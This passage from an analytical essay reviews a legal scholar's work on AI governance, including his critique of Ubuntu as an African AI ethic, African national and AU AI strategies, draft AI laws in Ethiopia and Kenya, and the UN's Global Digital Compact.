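The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute accused digital constitutionalists of "procedural fetishism", a preference for transparency and fair procedure over enforceable limits on power, and called for a treaty that would bind technology companies. Yilma considers such a treaty nearly impossible, for the reasons he gave in his work on privacy, and argues that soft law can prepare the way for binding law.

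His main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which drew on ethics guidelines that an expert group had published five years earlier. He regards such guidelines as a new generation of internet bills of rights. But the European Commission appointed that group and later proposed the Act, so the example shows an official body turning its own preparatory work into law. It is much weaker evidence that campaigners outside government can do the same.

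Yilma also mentions Greece, whose constitution gives everyone a right to take part in the information society, and court decisions on internet access in France in 2009 and Costa Rica in 2010. All three came before Snowden's disclosures, and he does not show that any internet bill of rights influenced them. He admits that such links are difficult to prove and suggests further research on them. Without that research, his claim that soft law gradually becomes binding is plausible but less well supported than his case against the treaty.

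## The governance of AI in Africa and at the United Nations

Most African government documents on AI are strategies, which set goals but are not binding. Yilma found little in them that amounts to a recognisably African ethics, and few signs that laws will follow.

### Ubuntu and the charge of epistemic injustice

Many scholars complain that Europeans and North Americans write AI ethics for everyone else. Some call this an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people as knowers. Yilma is concerned with what Fricker called testimonial injustice, in which listeners give people's words less credit because of who they are. On this view, developers and regulators ignore African ideas because they are African, regardless of their merit.

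The remedy scholars most often propose is Ubuntu, a southern African ethic which holds that "a person is a person through others". They hope it will balance a western emphasis on the independent, rational individual. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) summarised the complaint without trying to prove it, and then examined the remedy. He doubts that Ubuntu has clear principles, that anyone could apply it to AI, and that it represents the whole continent.

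Supporters describe Ubuntu as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus. Yilma finds this too general, and sees little evidence that solidarity or consensus is specifically African. Official texts do little to clarify the idea. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu next to a "communitarian ethos", although Ubuntu is itself communitarian, and next to freedom from discrimination, which is a universal right. That year UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also adopted a recommendation on AI ethics with a passage on living in interconnected societies. The passage cannot be very specific about Ubuntu because, according to Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of the drafters, they added it to include eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism as well.

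Yilma also doubts that a developer would know what to build after reading the Ubuntu saying that a person is a person through others. He accepts that engineers can design technology around values, but only if someone has spelled the values out first. People have used the word "Ubuntu" for a philosophy, an ideology and an approach to business, and the saying became popular only in the early 1990s. This is a reasonable objection, though it applies to much of AI ethics. A developer asked to build a fair system doesn't know what to build either until someone decides what counts as fair.

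Even Ubuntu's supporters agree that it belongs mainly to the south of the continent. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on African ethics, defines the field to exclude the Arab north, which is about a dozen countries. Yilma argues that Ubuntu is not firmly established even in South Africa. It appeared in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the current one, and research suggests that it played no significant part in the work of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

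He adds that attacks on African migrants in South Africa show how few people there live by Ubuntu. That proves little, because people often fail to live up to values they sincerely hold. Several judges on South Africa's Constitutional Court also drew on Ubuntu in 1995, when the court abolished the death penalty.

### Five national strategies

Yilma then looked for African ethics in the AI strategies of five countries. Mauritius, which published the continent's first in 2018, wrote mostly about economic benefits and only briefly mentioned needing a code of ethics. Egypt followed in 2019 and added a charter in 2023, in which it presented itself as the first Arab or African country to adhere to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ghana planned to circulate guidance from the OECD and UNESCO. Rwanda promised practical guidelines of its own but had not issued them when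 Yilma wrote.

Benin was the exception. Yilma sees an indirect echo of Ubuntu in its 2023 strategy, which lists people, the planet, prosperity, peace and solidarity among the ideas that should guide AI. This reading may be generous, because the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development begins with the first four in the same order, and Benin's drafters may simply have taken them from there.

Yilma acknowledges that five strategies are a small sample for fifty-five countries. He chose them because they were the only African national strategies published in English. Algeria's and Senegal's were in French. The survey also cannot show why governments left Ubuntu out. Yilma suggests that they may have found it too vague, or that few of their citizens follow it. The omission would not be evidence against Ubuntu if it resulted from who drafted the strategies. Yilma points out that digital ministries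 led most of the drafting, and that teams with ethicists would probably have paid more attention to ethics.

His conclusion about the continental documents is wrong as worded. He writes that, apart from Benin's strategy, no national or continental initiative refers to Ubuntu or implies it. But he has already quoted the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which proposes ethics guidelines that respect "values such as Ubuntu". In the abstract, he writes more accurately that such documents "rarely" refer to it.

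He discounts the reference because to "respect" a value, he says, suggests restraint, so the African Union was treating AI as a threat to African values instead of using those values to shape AI. This argument relies heavily on one verb, and guidelines that respect privacy normally tell people how to protect it. He makes a stronger point when he complains that the strategy never explains what Ubuntu would require.

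In a white paper of early 2024, an expert panel advising the African Union included a recommendation on "defining African AI ethics", but the strategy left it out. Yilma wants policymakers and scholars to take up that task. It is unclear how they could, because if Africa is too diverse for Ubuntu, it may also be too diverse for any other single list of values. He says he has a plural set of values in mind, but he does not propose any. The African Commission's experts did not propose a list either, and their draft study of April 2025 left "African stakeholders" to identify the values.

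### The case for Ubuntu

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Yilma's article, but other writers give reasons to resist it. A few months earlier, Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, had argued that an ethic can be African without being unique to Africa. Other cultures also value community, for example, but the idea is especially prominent in sub-Saharan thought. This is a good answer to Yilma's point about solidarity. It does not settle how widely the ethic is shared across Africa, since Segun claims to speak only of a significant number of peoples south of the Sahara.

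Segun also offers a more definite principle, taken from Metz: an act is right if it honours people's capacity for harmonious relationships. In such relationships, people identify with others, thinking as "we", and show solidarity by acting for their good. Segun uses the principle to condemn technology companies that take data from Africans without informed consent, or that pay poor wages to the workers who label it. The verdict is clear, but one hardly needs Ubuntu to reach it, since Segun's complaint that companies treat people as means and not as ends is also a Kantian one.

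Other writers have tried to show what Ubuntu would change. *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a University of Cape Town blog post, begins with much the same criticism as Yilma's, that authors praise Ubuntu without saying what it would change. But it also describes some exceptions, and the most useful one concerns consent. Under the usual approach to privacy, each person decides what happens to their own data, but data about one person often reveals something about others, as DNA does about relatives. Some authors therefore want communities to govern data as a shared resource.

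This comes closest to passing Yilma's second test, because it would change who has to agree before a company collects data. It is less clear that the idea depends on Ubuntu, since the post also credits it to feminist ethics. The post also covers work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use Ubuntu to criticise the dumping of AI's environmental harms on African communities. They warn that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can themselves marginalise women.

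Two further defences appear in a collection of articles that Yilma edited with Kebene Wodajo of ETH Zurich for the journal *Science and Public Policy*. The collection's editorial, *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), summarises both. Nanjala Nyabola agrees that people apply Ubuntu superficially, but concludes that they should engage with African philosophy more deeply. She thinks the AU AI Strategy is at least heading in the right direction ethically. Mujib Jimoh would combine values such as Ubuntu with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. This is a promising way to address the vagueness, because the charter already gives states legal duties on equality and discrimination.

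### Why the African Union wrote a strategy

Yilma wrote the editorial's section on the AU AI Strategy, where he asks why the African Union chose a strategy at all. Governments normally use a strategy to plan later laws and agencies. The European Union published its AI plans in 2018 and passed the AI Act in 2024. The African Union set out no similar path to a treaty or other continental rules.

Yilma attributes this to the timing of the strategy. In 2019, African ministers asked for work on a common position on AI, but progress was slow. In April 2024, the UN released the first draft of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among its member states on digital policy. The African Union did most of the work on its AI strategy between then and July, when its Executive Council of foreign ministers adopted it.

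At the July meeting Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the African Union Commission, told the ministers that the strategy and a companion document, the African Digital Compact, would together serve as an "advocacy" instrument for the African position in the UN negotiations. The Council then asked governments to promote the strategy in global talks on AI. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the strategy's main purpose was to influence the UN, and that it can hardly count as an instrument for governing AI in Africa.

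Faki's speech is good evidence of the strategy's main purpose, but the rest of the conclusion goes too far. The strategy includes objectives for 2030, which would be odd in a paper written only for negotiations that ended in September 2024. It also proposes a regional ethics board, and governments are expected to write national strategies in line with it. Yilma and Wodajo themselves discuss both, and find the text incoherent about what should come next. A simpler reading is that the African Union rushed out an ordinary strategy to have something to take to the UN.

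It seems to have gained little there. The Global Digital Compact covers many subjects besides AI, and its main results on AI were commitments to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Yilma and Wodajo think it leaves hardly any room for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki had mentioned.

### Strategies without laws

The editorial mainly warns that African policymakers will be "settling for less" than those in other regions if they adopt only strategies. A strategy does not ordinarily create a regulator or give anyone enforceable rights. Without a clear continental vision, countries also look abroad for models, as they did on cybercrime and data protection while the Malabo Convention lacked the ratifications to take effect. The AU AI Strategy even encourages this by giving as its examples of good practice the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill that had not become law and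 a British AI regulation that the government had not formally introduced.

The comparison with Europe is a little early. The European Union took about six years to get from its first plans to a law, and the AU AI Strategy was not yet eighteen months old when Yilma and Wodajo finished the editorial. African countries also have some binding rules that apply to AI, although these leave gaps. Another article in the collection, by Grace Mutung'u and two colleagues, describes how Worldcoin, a company that identifies people by their biometric data, breached Kenya's 2019 data protection law, in a case that also exposed problems with enforcement. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by automated processing alone, according to the University of Oxford's AI Atlas, a survey of AI in criminal justice.

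New laws may not solve the problem of copying, either. Yilma and Wodajo knew of only two African countries that had publicly begun to legislate on AI, Morocco and Ethiopia. They had a copy of Ethiopia's August 2025 draft and found it largely similar to the EU's AI Act. The draft takes a risk-based approach that bans certain AI systems, and it includes criminal penalties.

The draft also sets out the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute, a government body. Under a 2022 regulation, the Institute already develops and markets its own AI products, so it would be regulating its competitors. Yilma and Wodajo list these roles without objecting, which is surprising because Yilma had objected to a similar conflict of interest in the cybercrime bill's surveillance committee.

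Kenya published a bill in June 2026 that would avoid this conflict by creating an independent AI commissioner. The bill would also give developers and users of high-risk systems extra duties, according to *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), a note from the accounting firm EY. In the same month, Yilma and Mutung'u published *AI Regulation in Africa: Why Copying the European Model Won't Work* (2026), an article for The Conversation Africa that allAfrica reprinted. None of the three countries appears to have passed its bill yet.

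### The United Nations

In *The Global Governance of AI*, Yilma treats the Global Digital Compact as the main global instrument on AI to date, chiefly because it provides for two bodies, the International Scientific Panel on AI and a global dialogue. The panel was launched in September 2025, according to United Nations University's web page *Governance of AI*. The dialogue resembles the permanent forum that Yilma had proposed for privacy.

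Routledge presents the book as the first comprehensive study of the UN's role in governing AI. The chapters "Lessons from History" and "Towards a Constructive Approach" follow one on the UN. According to the publisher's summary, Yilma (2025) moves past the usual analogies for AI and looks instead at how the world has governed outer space and data. The summary does not explain what makes his approach "constructive", so it is hard to judge without reading the book how much he expects of the UN or what powers he would give it.

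In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020) had already suggested that people working on AI look to outer space as a comparison. She pointed out that countries signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, in the middle of the Cold War and before anyone had walked on the moon.

The 1967 space treaty counts against Yilma's earlier doubts that powerful states would accept a strong treaty, since rival superpowers agreed to binding rules on a technology that mattered greatly to both. The difference may be that very few governments could reach space at the time, whereas companies in many countries build and sell AI. The example of data fits his doubts much better, since the UN has only non-binding guidelines on it.

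### The visit to Addis Ababa and the Ethiopian bill

Yilma soon presented his research to Ethiopian officials. On 20 December 2025 he lectured in Addis Ababa on AI and cybersecurity at an event organised by the Ethiopian Cybersecurity Association and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The two organisations had also commissioned a policy brief from him on the subject, separate from the one IGAD invited him to write. At INSA he lectured senior officials on global approaches to cybercrime.

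His best chance to influence AI law directly was his meeting with the legal director of the Ethiopian AI Institute and her colleague. According to the University of Leeds, they promised to incorporate his comments on the draft bill before sending it on for adoption. The university's account is its own publicity and does not describe the comments. Given the article he published six months later, he may well have advised them to rely less on the European model.

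Neither policy brief appears to be public. The editorial for *Science and Public Policy* had been accepted by the end of 2025. He was editing a second collection on African AI governance, for the journal *Technology and Regulation*, but it is unclear whether it has come out.

The bill has moved slowly. In June 2026 Yilma and Mutung'u counted Ethiopia among the countries that had "tabled" draft AI laws, which could mean the bill had reached parliament, but nothing else confirms this. In July the AI Atlas still described Ethiopia's rules on AI as a national policy, supplemented by laws on areas like data protection and cybercrime.

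In September, after national elections, the Council of Ministers sent parliament several bills. *Council of Ministers Refers Key Bills to HPR* (2026), an Ethiopian News Agency report on allAfrica, lists a bill on national data governance that is meant partly to expand AI research. The AI bill is not on the list, and there is no sign that it had become law by early December 2026.
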